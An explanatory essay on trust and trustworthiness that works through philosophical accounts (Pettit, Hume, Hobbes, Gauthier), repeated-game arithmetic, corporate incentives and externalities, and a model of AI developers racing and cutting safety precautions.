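In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) describes trust in the rich sense as openly relying on someone in the expectation that this will itself give them more reason to prove reliable.

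Pettit uses the example of a bus driver. A visitor can rely on the driver to follow the advertised route even if he never notices her. But if she tells him that she doesn't know the town and is counting on him to say when they reach the hospital, she is trusting him in Pettit's sense. She might expect him to remember for any of three reasons. He may be loyal, for instance because he is her friend. He may be virtuous, and help her because he thinks it right. Or he may be prudent, and want to keep a regular passenger. Prudence here is close to Hardin's encapsulated interest.

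Pettit's fourth reason is that the driver probably likes people to think well of him. By asking for his help, the visitor has shown that she thinks he is a decent man. If he forgets her, he will lose her good opinion, and perhaps that of the passengers who overheard. Her trust therefore creates part of the motive it relies on. This can work even on a driver who is neither loyal nor virtuous and has nothing else to gain.

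This motive's main weakness is that it depends on others finding out how the actor behaved. A driver who wants to seem helpful has no reason to help if he expects the visitor to blame his silence on the traffic noise. Pettit doubts that people can rationally trust one another on the basis of Internet contact alone. A company that wants a good name has a strong reason to announce faults that doctors would soon discover, but an equally strong reason to conceal those they wouldn't. The visitor's method is also hard to copy on a large scale, because a patient who privately believes in the maker of her pacemaker has not shown her good opinion to anyone who could lose it.

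### Whether an organisation can have motives

Most of these accounts describe individuals, and a company may not be able to want or care about anything. Hawley notes that Baier herself did not think her account could easily cover organisations. The pacemaker company's staff may feel goodwill towards patients and still have no say over the recall. An organisation can also behave well without such goodwill if its employees follow sensible procedures.

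Hawley makes the point about procedures in arguing against Miranda Fricker, who claimed that a group can vouch for what it tells people when its members have jointly committed themselves to being trustworthy. Hawley thinks an official statement is more like a reading from a complicated machine. The people who design, run and maintain it are responsible for its accuracy, but none of them personally vouches for the reading. Anyone misled by the statement can resent those people without knowing who they are, as a householder resents whoever painted graffiti on her door but not the wind that blew litter into her garden. And if a propaganda agency misleads the public because all its staff do their jobs well, people can resent whoever set it up.

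She adds that people need the idea of trustworthiness for individuals because individuals have no general duty to be reliable, and the idea picks out the matters in which they do have such a duty. With institutions, she argues, people can simply demand reliability in everything that matters to them, "or at least we can require this of our public institutions". That qualification matters because a private company, like an individual, can refuse many of the demands that people make of it. To tell which of its failures wrong someone, people still need to know what it has taken on or what the law requires of it.

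In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) argues that people can trust organisations as well as rely on them. He concedes that resentment towards a company may be a mistake. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed 11 workers, many people were angry with BP itself. But some philosophers hold that resentment calls on the wrongdoer to feel the pain it has caused, and a company can't feel anything. Others reply that companies have a working equivalent of guilt.

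Bennett argues that, whatever the truth about resentment, trusting an organisation is different from relying on it. A corrupt politician may rely on the courts' failings to keep him out of prison, but nobody would say he trusts the courts. On Bennett's view, people trust an organisation when they rely on it because they think well of its commitments and its capacity to act on them. He also disputes the comparison with a machine. If residents suspect a factory of polluting their water, they can test the waste water, study the evidence the company submitted to a regulator, or take the company at its word. Taking its word makes them vulnerable in a way that relying on a thermometer does not, because the company may have chosen its words to mislead them.

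Clark (2024) goes further and argues that organisations, including businesses, can respond to other people's reliance on them by reasoning about the obligations it creates and making sure they act on those obligations. If so, companies can be trustworthy in something like Jones's sense as well as Hawley's.

Bennett seems to be right about commitments. A company can adopt a policy of reporting faults, give someone the job of carrying it out and dismiss managers who obstruct it, and these measures can outlast the people who wrote the policy. Goodwill is harder to attribute to a company. People who praise a company's caring culture are probably describing whom it hires, what it rewards, and who has the authority to stop a shipment. These arrangements can have many of the same effects as a person's goodwill, but new owners can change them within months.

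### When circumstances change

A patient who wants a working pacemaker does not need the manufacturer to care about her. Any lasting motive will do, so the dispute over motives matters to her mainly because different motives fail in different circumstances.

| Account | The pacemaker company is trustworthy if | It may stop being so when |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | It is very likely to announce the fault, for whatever reason | That reason no longer applies |
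| Encapsulated interest | It wants to keep its patients and their doctors as customers | It plans to leave the business |
| Goodwill | The people in charge care what happens to patients | Other people take charge |
| Being counted on | Its managers treat patients' dependence as a compelling reason | A rival consideration, such as bankruptcy, becomes more pressing |
| Commitment | It has undertaken to report faults and does so | It withdraws or narrows the undertaking |
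| Virtue | It takes proper care of whatever anyone entrusts to it | Years of hiring and promotion change its character |
| Good opinion | It wants people to think well of it | Nobody is paying attention |

A company that is honest only out of self-interest may stop being honest when its finances change. Suppose a company finds a fault in its pacemakers. A recall would cost it £40 million, while a cover-up would cost it £200 million in lost sales if anyone discovered it. If the company cares only about money, it will announce the fault as long as the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. Now suppose it plans to sell its pacemaker business next year, so that discovery would cost it only £50 million. It will now keep quiet unless the chance of discovery is above 80 per cent. The patients are in as much danger as before, and they may not know about the sale.

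A company that keeps its commitments would announce the fault in both cases if it had promised to report such faults. But it might do nothing about a danger nobody foresaw when it made the promise. Managers who really care about patients would be more likely to act on the unforeseen danger, but patients have little way of knowing whether the next managers will care as much.

Most actors have several motives at once, as Banu points out in *Whom Do We Trust?*; someone may even honor the trust of a person he hates because he thinks betraying it would be wrong. Mixed motives make conduct more stable, since one motive may remain when another weakens, but they also make conduct harder to interpret. If honesty has always been profitable for the pacemaker company, its honest record is consistent with caring about patients and with caring only about money. Patients would learn much more from how the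 company acted when honesty meant losing money.

An actor's circumstances also change when it gains power. If the pacemaker company bought all its rivals, patients could no longer switch to another company, and it would have less reason to fear losing them or their good opinion. The company's goodwill and commitments could survive the takeover, but patients would have less protection if they had misjudged either.

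## How far does enlightened self-interest go?

An actor that cares only about its own gain may still be honest for years, because people who feel cheated stop dealing with it. Simple arithmetic shows when this motive is strong enough to keep an actor honest and when it isn't. Philosophers since Thomas Hobbes have argued about what to say to someone who has noticed that dishonesty is sometimes in their interest.

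### Three motives

Narrow self-interest means pursuing one's own gain without regard to how others will respond later. Enlightened self-interest means serving others because doing so benefits oneself in the long run. Someone who cares about others for their own sake treats harm to them as a reason to act differently, whether or not it will ever affect him.

Suppose a carpenter borrows £1,000 from a neighbour and leaves a gold watch worth £1,500 as security. All three motives give him a reason to repay, because he gets the watch back, he keeps his credit, and the neighbour gets money she needs. David Hume used a loan to make the point about credit. As *Hume, Justice and Sympathy* (Botros, 2015) explains it, a borrower who repays may get another loan when he needs one, and other people may become readier to help him. The neighbour can't tell from the repayment which of the three motives the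 carpenter had.

Now suppose there was no watch, and the neighbour has died. Her notebook records only £600 of the debt, and her widower cannot afford to sue. A carpenter with only narrow self-interest pays nothing. One with enlightened self-interest pays £600, because the widower could show the notebook to everyone in town. One who cares about the widower pays the full £1,000. Botros cites the philosopher Rachel Cohon's point that a prudent person will not do a just act if he sees no link between it and his own interests, however long-term.

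The third carpenter differs from the second because he would pay the other £400 even though nobody knows he owes it. Hume, in the *Conclusion* to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), thought it confused to call such a man self-interested because paying makes him happy. A generous man loses no more by spending his money on other people than a miser does by spending his on gratifying his avarice, so concern for others need not be a sacrifice.

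Alexis de Tocqueville gave enlightened self-interest its best-known name, "self-interest rightly understood", in *Democracy in America*. He found that Americans in the 1830s used it to explain nearly everything they did, including giving time and money to the public. He suspected that they were being unfair to themselves, since they also acted on generous impulses but were reluctant to admit it. He thought the principle could not make anyone virtuous on its own or produce great sacrifices, but that it led people to make small ones every day, which gradually became habits. He expected both great virtue and serious wrongdoing to be rarer in a society that lived by it, and he thought this would be better on balance.

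### When honesty pays

Suppose farmers pay a grain store to keep their wheat over the winter. The owner makes £10,000 a year by looking after it properly. In any year he could secretly swap the wheat for a cheaper grade and make £50,000 instead. If the farmers find out, they all leave, and he never earns anything again.

Let *c* be his earnings in a year when he deals honestly, *b* his earnings in a year when he cheats, and *p* the chance that the farmers find out. Let *δ* be the value to him today of £1 next year. If *δ* is 0.9, £1 next year is worth £0.90 to him now, because he is impatient or because the business might close for some other reason.

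If he stays honest, his earnings are worth *c* + *cδ* + *cδ*² + … = *c*/(1 − *δ*), which comes to £100,000. He gets £10,000 of that this year, and the remaining *cδ*/(1 − *δ*), or £90,000, comes later. By cheating this year he gains an extra *b* − *c*, or £40,000, and runs a risk *p* of losing the £90,000. Keeping faith therefore pays when

*p* × *cδ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *b* − *c*,

which is the same as

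*p* ≥ (*b* − *c*)(1 − *δ*)/(*cδ*).

With these numbers the threshold is 40 × 0.1/9, or about 0.44. If the chance of discovery is 60 per cent, cheating once and then being honest is worth £86,000 on average, which is less than the owner would make by staying honest throughout. If the chance is 30 per cent, cheating once is worth £113,000, which is more. The threshold is the same for a plan to cheat every year until the farmers notice.

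Game theorists call this a repeated game. It explains how farmers can safely leave their wheat with a man who cares nothing for them. When the temptation is small, they don't need to be very vigilant. If he could make only £20,000 by cheating, an 11 per cent chance of discovery would keep him honest. Small communities often have a far better chance than that of catching a cheat. In *Internet Capital*, Hardin (2004) describes small societies in which everyone monitors everyone else and people can mostly rely on one another without any government.

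But suppose that after a bad harvest the price of good wheat soars, and the owner could make £500,000 from the swap. The threshold is now 490 × 0.1/9, or about 5.4, which is impossible for a probability. He would gain £490,000 by cheating and lose at most £90,000, so he will cheat even if he is certain the farmers will find out. No detection rate is high enough to deter him once *b* exceeds £100,000, the value of his whole honest career.

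| Earnings from cheating once | Value today of £1 next year | Lowest chance of discovery that keeps the owner honest |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 90p | 11% |
| £50,000 | 95p | 21% |
| £50,000 | 90p | 44% |
| £50,000 | 80p | 100% |
| £500,000 | 90p | No chance is high enough |

Patience matters about as much as the size of the prize. An owner who values next year's pound at 80p will be honest only if the farmers would always catch him cheating, and one who values it at less will cheat even then.

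### Where the argument runs out

Hardin accepts that a wish to keep a relationship going cannot secure exchanges of very great value, even between people who have dealt with each other for years. He asks to whom you would sell your house in return for twenty years of monthly payments if no court would enforce the agreement.

The argument also fails when the relationship is about to end. If the owner is retiring after this winter, he has no future earnings to lose, and £50,000 is better than £10,000 even if discovery is certain. If the farmers don't know he is retiring and have a 60 per cent chance of noticing a swap, it would pay him to cheat in each of his last three years. If they do know the date, and know that he cares only about money, they will take their wheat elsewhere in the final year. He then has nothing to lose in the year before, so they should leave a year earlier, and the same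 reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the day the store opened. Real businesses mostly avoid this problem because nobody knows which year will be the last.

However, everyone's life has a last round. Tocqueville saw this problem and wrote that enlightened self-interest would be "very insufficient" if it took only this world into account, since many sacrifices are rewarded only in another. In effect, only people who believe in an afterlife have no last round.

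Cheating that nobody is likely to notice defeats the argument too. Suppose the farmers have a 5 per cent chance of spotting a swap. An owner who cheats every year will last about twenty years on average before they catch him, and his expected earnings are worth £345,000 today, compared with £100,000 from honesty. The farmers may be pleased that they caught him in the end, but he had no reason to regret his decision. (What governs his behaviour, strictly speaking, is his own estimate of *p*. An owner who overestimates his cunning will sometimes cheat when honesty would have paid him better.)

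So far the farmers have been able to ruin the owner by leaving. If his is the only store within a day's drive, many of them will have to stay, as people who deal with a powerful actor usually do. Suppose he would lose only a quarter of his future earnings if they found out. The threshold is then four times as high, about 178 per cent, so he will cheat even if discovery is certain. With these numbers, the risk of detection can keep him honest only if he would lose at least 44 per cent of his future earnings when caught.

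Some victims cannot respond at all. Suppose the owner saves money by burying old pesticide that will reach the village wells in sixty years. The people who will drink from those wells have no wheat to take elsewhere, and many of them have not been born. Even if he expected to face a bill of £1 million when the poison arrived, discounting it at 90p in the pound per year would reduce it to about £1,800 in his decision today. People alive now who never deal with the store also have no business to withdraw if it harms them.

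### Hobbes's Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes gave the objection about very large prizes to a character he called the Foole. The Foole admits that people make agreements, or covenants, and that breaking them is unjust. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, particularly when the prize would let the winner ignore other people's reproaches and even "the power of other men". His example is seizing a kingdom.

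In *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Zenzinger describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which one party moves first. The first person does her part, and the second then decides whether to do his. If she can see that he would gain by letting her down, she won't do her part, and both lose the benefits of cooperation.

Hobbes replies that nobody is strong or clever enough to survive without allies. Someone who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. No group that understood this would accept him, so his safety would depend on other people's mistakes, which he has no right to count on. A rebel who wins a kingdom has been lucky, since he could not reasonably have expected to succeed, and others learn from his example to overthrow him in turn.

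Hobbes's argument is an early version of the repeated-game argument, with a much larger penalty. The grain store's owner risks £90,000, whereas the covenant-breaker risks losing everyone's protection and perhaps his life. A larger penalty can deter even when discovery is unlikely. If discovery would cost the owner £900,000, a 5 per cent chance of it would be enough to deter him from a £40,000 gain.

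Hobbes's reply works against someone who needs allies and cannot hide what he has done. It works less well against a secret cheat, who has declared nothing to anyone. It also doesn't fully answer the Foole's own example, because a man who has won a kingdom has many people to protect him and few who can throw him out. Hobbes can still say that such attempts usually fail. That may well have been true of rebellions, but it gives no reason for restraint to someone whose odds are good.

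Hobbes thought that a man who refrains from injustice because he is afraid is merely "guiltless" rather than just, since his will follows "the apparent benefit of what he is to do". A just man would scorn to owe his contentment to fraud, but Hobbes thought this sort of courage was rare. He therefore wanted a sovereign who could make the punishment for breaking a covenant outweigh the gain.

### Hume's sensible knave

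The Foole wants one enormous prize, while Hume's "sensible knave" is more modest and probably more common. The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule and usually follows it, but he "takes advantage of all the exceptions", stealing only when the theft will add a good deal to his fortune and do no noticeable damage to society. In the grain store, he would swap the wheat in the years when the inspector was ill.

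Hume admits that it would be "a little difficult" to find an answer that convinces someone who thinks this reasoning needs one. He points out that knaves are often less clever than they think. They plan to cheat in moderation and in secret, but when a tempting opportunity comes along, they go too far and lose their reputation for good. This shows only that some knaves misjudge their chances. The owner who faced a 5 per cent risk each year came out well ahead, even though the farmers were bound to catch him eventually.

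Hume relies more on how honest people feel. They hate treachery too much for any profit to make up for it, and they value looking back on their conduct with satisfaction. In his view, even a knave who is never caught has given up his character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

The calculation can include these feelings. If swapping the wheat would make the owner feel as bad as losing £40,000, he won't do it for a gain of £40,000, even with no chance of discovery. Guilt doesn't depend on being caught, so it covers exactly the cases in which the repeated-game argument is weakest. But the knave feels no guilt. Hume concedes that a man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost "a considerable motive to virtue", and that he will probably behave accordingly. Hume has explained why honest people stay honest when nobody is looking, but he has not given the knave a reason to be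 honest.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) tried to give the knave such a reason. He distinguishes two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever best serves her own interests. A constrained maximiser is disposed to keep to fair cooperative arrangements with others who will do the same, even when she could gain by breaking them.

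A straightforward maximiser who takes a longer view is still a straightforward maximiser, not a constrained one. Zenzinger quotes Gauthier as saying that someone who gives up immediate gains to win others' trust "exhibits no real constraint". The grain store's owner is a straightforward maximiser even in the years when he is honest, and so is Hobbes's covenant-keeper.

Gauthier argues that a self-interested person would choose to become a constrained maximiser. Suppose two strangers make an agreement that each can keep or break. Each earns 3 if both keep it and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that person earns 4 and the other earns 1. Breaking the agreement earns one more than keeping it, whatever the other person does, so being a straightforward maximiser looks like the better choice.

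But constrained maximisers keep agreements only with people they believe to be like themselves. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximisers would get 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser would find no one to exploit and would get 2. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh sums up the conclusion that it is rational for people to acquire the moral disposition because it benefits them, and rational to act on it once they have it.

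If this works, it improves greatly on the repeated-game argument, because it doesn't require the strangers to meet again. *Trust, Trade, and Moral Progress* (Anomaly 2017) quotes the economist Robert Frank on a married woman who has the chance to have an affair. If she were genuinely trustworthy, she would not be motivated to cheat "even if the world were to end at midnight". Her husband has good reason to prefer her to someone who is faithful only because she expects an affair to be discovered.

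The advantage of a trustworthy disposition depends on whether people can see who has it. Frank himself observed that seeming trustworthy without being so has even greater advantages. Parfit (2001) makes the same point against Gauthier, and it goes back to Plato's story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to take over a kingdom.

A faker who has probability *f* of convincing constrained maximisers that she is one of them earns 4 when she succeeds and 2 when she fails, so her average is 2 + 2*f*. An honest person among other honest people earns 3, so faking is more profitable than honesty if *f* is more than a half. In the lie-detection experiments that Bond and DePaulo combined, people believed 53 per cent of strangers' lies, which would be just enough to make faking more profitable. If only half the population is honest, the threshold falls to a third, because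 honest people then lose money to fakers.

With a larger prize, a faker can succeed far less often and still come out ahead. If breaking an agreement with someone who keeps it earned 102 instead of 4, a faker would need to fool only slightly more than one person in a hundred.

Anomaly thinks faking is harder than this suggests. Most people feel guilt or shame when they break their word, and he argues that evolution has made us better at noticing the involuntary facial expressions that give liars away. The lie-detection results give reason to doubt how much that helps. He is more persuasive when he says it is hard to keep up a pretence through repeated dealings with people who share information about cheats. But then the faker is behaving well because she fears discovery, just as the grain store's owner does, and Gauthier's argument was supposed to work without that fear. She will also stop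 behaving well when the prize is big enough.

Zenzinger, following the philosopher Richmond Campbell, points out that even perfect insight into people's characters would not be enough unless their dispositions were also impossible to change. Suppose a woman is sincerely constrained on Monday, and her partner sees this and signs the contract. On Tuesday, after he has done his part, she would gain by becoming a straightforward maximiser again. If she can do so, he was foolish to sign. Zenzinger suggests that Gauthier could argue that it is rational for her to give up the ability to change. That may be true, but people can't always give up an ability just because it would be useful to do so.

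Parfit's further objection applies even to someone who has acquired the disposition and can't be mistaken for anything else. It may be in her interest to have a disposition, and rational to acquire it, yet irrational to act on it. His main example is threats. A country might be safer if it were disposed to answer a nuclear attack in kind, but once the attack has come, carrying out the threat would only kill more people.

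According to Anomaly, Gauthier accepted that carrying out such a threat would be irrational, and allowed people to abandon some commitments that turn out badly. The worry, as Anomaly describes it, is about commitments that leave people worse off than if they had never made them. Such an exception is sensible for threats, but it would seriously weaken a promise. Suppose the grain store guarantees to replace any wheat that spoils. The guarantee brings in a few extra customers each year, and then a flood ruins the whole harvest. Honouring it would now cost the owner far more than he ever made from it, so he could claim the exception in the one year when the farmers really needed the guarantee.

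Gauthier gives people a good reason to become trustworthy if their friends and colleagues can read them fairly well, they cannot change their character at will, and their temptations are moderate. Most people are in roughly that position for much of their lives, but a large organisation often isn't. Outsiders find it hard to read, it can replace the people who made its promises, and the prizes that tempt it may be enormous.

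### What character adds

In *The Value of Trust*, Simpson (2023) considers an egoist who cares about other people's welfare only when it affects her own. She can see the benefits of cooperation as well as anyone, and she may choose to rely on people's word because this works better than threatening or deceiving them. A society that looks trusting could consist largely of people like her.

Simpson thinks such a society would lack stability, among other things. If a person does what others want only because they have threatened or misled her, she stops once she escapes the threat or discovers the lie. If she regards their trust as a reason in itself, a change in her circumstances is less likely to remove that reason. He argues against Hardin that many important cases of trustworthiness make no sense as attempts to gain rewards or avoid penalties, and that the moral character of the people involved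 plausibly explains them.

The results of the first trust game support him. Many receivers gave back more than they had been sent, even though cheating carried no penalty. Their character may explain this, but some may have been following habits that pay off in everyday life, as Tocqueville described, or trying to look decent in front of the experimenters. Just as many receivers behaved almost exactly as the knave would have.

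Character can also keep someone honest when self-interest falls slightly short. When the farmers have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a £50,000 swap, the owner gains £40,000 by cheating and can expect to lose £27,000. He will stay honest if he is decent enough to give up the £13,000 difference, as many people are. If the prize were £500,000 and discovery were certain, he would have to give up £400,000 to stay honest. Better detection cannot reduce that figure, so the farmers' wheat is safe only with an unusually honest man or under much heavier penalties.

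The chance of discovery depends partly on other people's characters. Suppose a laboratory technician tests a sample and realises what the owner has done. Her report would cost him £90,000 in future earnings, so he could offer her £80,000 to suppress it and still be better off. She might refuse for fear that someone will discover the bribe, but then that person must be hard to bribe too. Somewhere in this chain, the farmers are probably relying on somebody who would tell the truth at her own expense.

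Relying on character is still risky. Simpson says that trust is unstable when betrayal is attractive and carries little penalty, or when the trusted person is weak or easily tempted, and he calls this "hardly a marginal possibility". Knowing that character matters also doesn't help anyone recognise it. Even the widower who receives an extra £400 that he had no record of can't be quite sure of the carpenter's character, because the carpenter may be expecting him to mention it to the bank manager.

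## When does a private actor's interest serve the public good?

The owner of the grain store stayed honest out of self-interest as long as the farmers could catch him cheating and take their wheat elsewhere. Economists have argued much more broadly that people trading for their own gain can end up serving society as a whole. This claim goes back to Adam Smith, who wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that we get our dinner because the butcher, the brewer and the baker look after their own interests. He added that an "invisible hand" often leads someone who intends only his own gain to promote the good of society.

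Smith did not think people were wholly selfish. He opened his earlier book, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, by observing that people care about the happiness of others even when they get nothing from it except the pleasure of seeing it (Gold 2014, *Trustworthiness and Motivations*). And his argument about markets works only under certain conditions.

### What the invisible hand needs

Suppose a baker can make a loaf for £1.50, and a customer would pay up to £3 for it. If he sells it to her for £2, he gains 50p and she gains £1. Society is then £1.50 better off, even though neither of them was thinking about society.

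The customer is safer if there is a second baker nearby. Without one, the first could charge £2.90, and anyone willing to pay only £2 would go without a loaf, even though it costs less than £2 to make. The customer also needs to know what she is buying. If the baker can bulk out his flour with chalk and she can't taste the difference, he gains by doing it, and an honest rival with higher costs may go out of business.

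The sale must also do little harm to anyone else. Suppose smoke from the oven does £2 of damage to a neighbour's washing for every loaf. The baker and the customer still gain £1.50 between them, so they will go on trading, but the three people together are 50p worse off. Economists call this harm an externality. Competition doesn't protect the neighbour and may make matters worse for her, because a baker who pays for a cleaner oven has to charge more than one who doesn't.

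If a baker's neighbour can sue him for the £2 of damage each loaf causes, the baker will clean up or stop baking. But this remedy works only if the baker can afford to pay.

### Harm too large to pay for

Suppose a company is considering a project that would earn it $30 billion and bring other people $30 billion in benefits. The project also has a 2 per cent chance of doing $5 trillion of harm to others. A court would hold the company liable for all of that harm, but the company could pay at most $1 trillion, which is everything it owns.

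The company expects to gain 30 − 0.02 × 1,000 = $10 billion, so it goes ahead. The expected gain for society as a whole is 30 + 30 − 0.02 × 5,000 = −$40 billion. Compensation only moves money from the company to the victims, so it doesn't change society's total. The company would accept any risk of disaster below 3 per cent, but society should accept only a risk below 1.2 per cent.

The cap on what the company can pay also gives it less reason to be careful. Suppose it could spend $20 billion on precautions that would cut the chance of disaster to 0.5 per cent.

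| | Without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 2% | 0.5% |
| Company's expected gain | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Society's expected gain | −$40 billion | $15 billion |

The precautions would turn a bad project into a good one, but the company would lose $5 billion by paying for them.

A government could require the company to insure against the full $5 trillion, if any insurer would take the business. The premium would be at least $100 billion, so the company would drop the project. But it would also drop the safer version, which would earn it $30 billion but cost it $20 billion in precautions and at least $25 billion in premiums. Society would lose a project worth $15 billion, because the company would pay for all the harm it might do but collect only half of the benefits. Even full liability can therefore stop projects that are worth doing.

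The example also assumes that everyone knows the risk is 2 per cent. In practice the company usually makes the estimate, and it has $10 billion at stake in the result.

### What managers are paid for

A company's managers make its decisions, and they may lose much less than the company if things go badly. Suppose the chance of disaster were 4 per cent. The company would expect to lose $10 billion, so its shareholders would want to cancel the project. But suppose its chief executive would get a $30 million bonus for launching the project and lose $500 million in shares and future pay after a disaster. The chief executive would expect to gain $10 million by going ahead.

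Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, hires an agent who has other interests and knows more about his own actions than the principal does. The usual remedy is to pay the agent for results. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why this can backfire when the agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them.

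Suppose the manager of a chemical plant divides a 50-hour week between raising output and checking that the valves are sound. On a flat salary she has no financial reason to neglect either, so she might spend 20 hours on the valves. Then her employer introduces a bonus that earns her an extra £100 for each hour she spends on output. Each hour she spends on the valves now costs her £100 in lost bonus, so she will cut those hours until the last one is worth that much to her in pride or peace of mind. A larger bonus makes her cut them further. The employer can't correct this by also paying her for sound valves, because nobody can tell how sound they are until one fails.

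Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when a measurable task and an unmeasurable one compete for the same person's attention, the best bonus for the measurable task may be small or zero. This depends on the person being willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a flat salary. They also saw an advantage in giving the two tasks to different people.

The US Navy adopted a similar system after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which looked for lessons in other dangerous industries, the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A third office enforces the safety rules. As of the commission's 2011 report, the Navy had not lost a submarine certified under this system.

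BP is a less encouraging example. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite the US Chemical Safety Board's finding that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had undermined safety at the company's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed workers in 2005. Investors can see output and costs every quarter, but they can't see which accidents a company has prevented.

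### Racing

Competition can also weaken the incentive to be careful, even for a company that would prefer to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for AI developers.

In one model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

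Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it wins one race in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. No team wants to change its mind when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

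*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

When *µ* and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of a half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to a half, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, but five teams still face a 60 per cent risk.

The two teams gain nothing by cutting their safety equally. Each still wins half the time, as it would have if both had been completely safe, but its chance of ending up with a working system has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent. Neither can improve its position by being more careful alone, because it would then lose the race more often.

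Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams in the first example knew their own and each other's abilities, the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 67 per cent. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. It can reduce the danger when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

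The model shows how careful people can end up taking risks that none of them wants. Its percentages depend on assumptions such as a single prize and a direct trade-off between safety and speed, so they are not forecasts. Many businesses don't face that trade-off, because an accident would set them back more than precautions would.

Even a company that cares about the public can be tempted to take on a dangerous project when it is in a race. Suppose a more careless rival would take on the $30 billion project if the company turned it down, with a 3 per cent chance of disaster. Society's expected loss would then be $90 billion instead of $40 billion, so the careful company can argue that it does some good by taking the project first. The argument is valid if the company is right about its rival. But every company that thinks it is the careful one can make the same argument, and each new entrant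 makes the race more crowded.

### Friedman, Hart and Zingales

In a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, the economist Milton Friedman argued against asking managers to give up profits that come at the public's expense. Managers work for the owners, he wrote, and a manager who spends the owners' money on good causes is in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the proceeds, without being elected to do either. Owners who want to help others can do so with their dividends.

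Friedman expected managers to obey the law and ordinary ethical custom, and elsewhere he wrote of open competition without deception or fraud. These requirements are close to the first two conditions for the invisible hand. He mostly left it to the government to deal with harm to outsiders, which is sensible as long as the government makes adequate rules.

But companies influence those rules. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that the American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the oil industry's safety standards while also serving as the industry's chief lobbyist. The government adopted many of the institute's standards as regulations, although an industry representative told the commission that they increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". The institute also resisted for years a rule requiring every company to have a full safety management system, and the government adopted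 the rule only after the 2010 blowout. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, where many of the same companies operated under different rules.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept Friedman's view that managers should serve the owners. But they argue that many owners care about more than money, and that leaving good works to individuals makes sense only if individuals can do them as cheaply as the company. If a factory could spend £1 million to avoid polluting a river, and cleaning the river afterwards would cost £3 million, it would be wasteful to pollute it and let shareholders pay for the clean-up from their dividends. Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on such choices.

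A shareholder vote could stop the risky project even if shareholders are only slightly unselfish. Someone who owns a billionth of the company would lose $10 on average if it cancelled the project, but cancelling would spare everyone else an expected loss of $50 billion.

In practice, most shareholders own their shares through funds, which usually vote on their behalf, and many of those at risk own no shares. Hart and Zingales also describe how a buyer who cares only about profit could take over a conscientious company. Each small shareholder might accept the higher price, reasoning that her few shares won't decide whether the takeover succeeds. Some founders set up a nonprofit or a benefit corporation partly to guard against this.

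In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, seemed to side with Friedman's opponents. It had endorsed putting shareholders first since 1997, but now 181 of its members signed a statement promising to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita looked for signs that the signers had changed anything. In an earlier survey, 48 companies had told them who approved the decision to sign, and only one named its board of directors. *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) covers the governance documents of more than 100 public companies that had signed. Many had updated their governance guidelines by the end of 2020, but most kept their commitment to putting shareholders first, and the updates generally did nothing to improve the standing of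 other groups. The companies also kept paying directors in ways that tied the directors' interests closely to the share price. When shareholders formally asked companies to put the statement into practice, most replied that it didn't require them to change how they treated anyone.

Documents don't show how a company treats its staff or its neighbours, and some signers may have been treating them well already. But a board that intends to give up profit to benefit others would probably discuss it first.

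### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

An industry can make stronger promises than a single company, because no member has to fear that less careful rivals will undercut it. The researcher Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. The US chemical industry was in that position in the 1980s. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell to 14 per cent by 1990, less than half its level in 1980.

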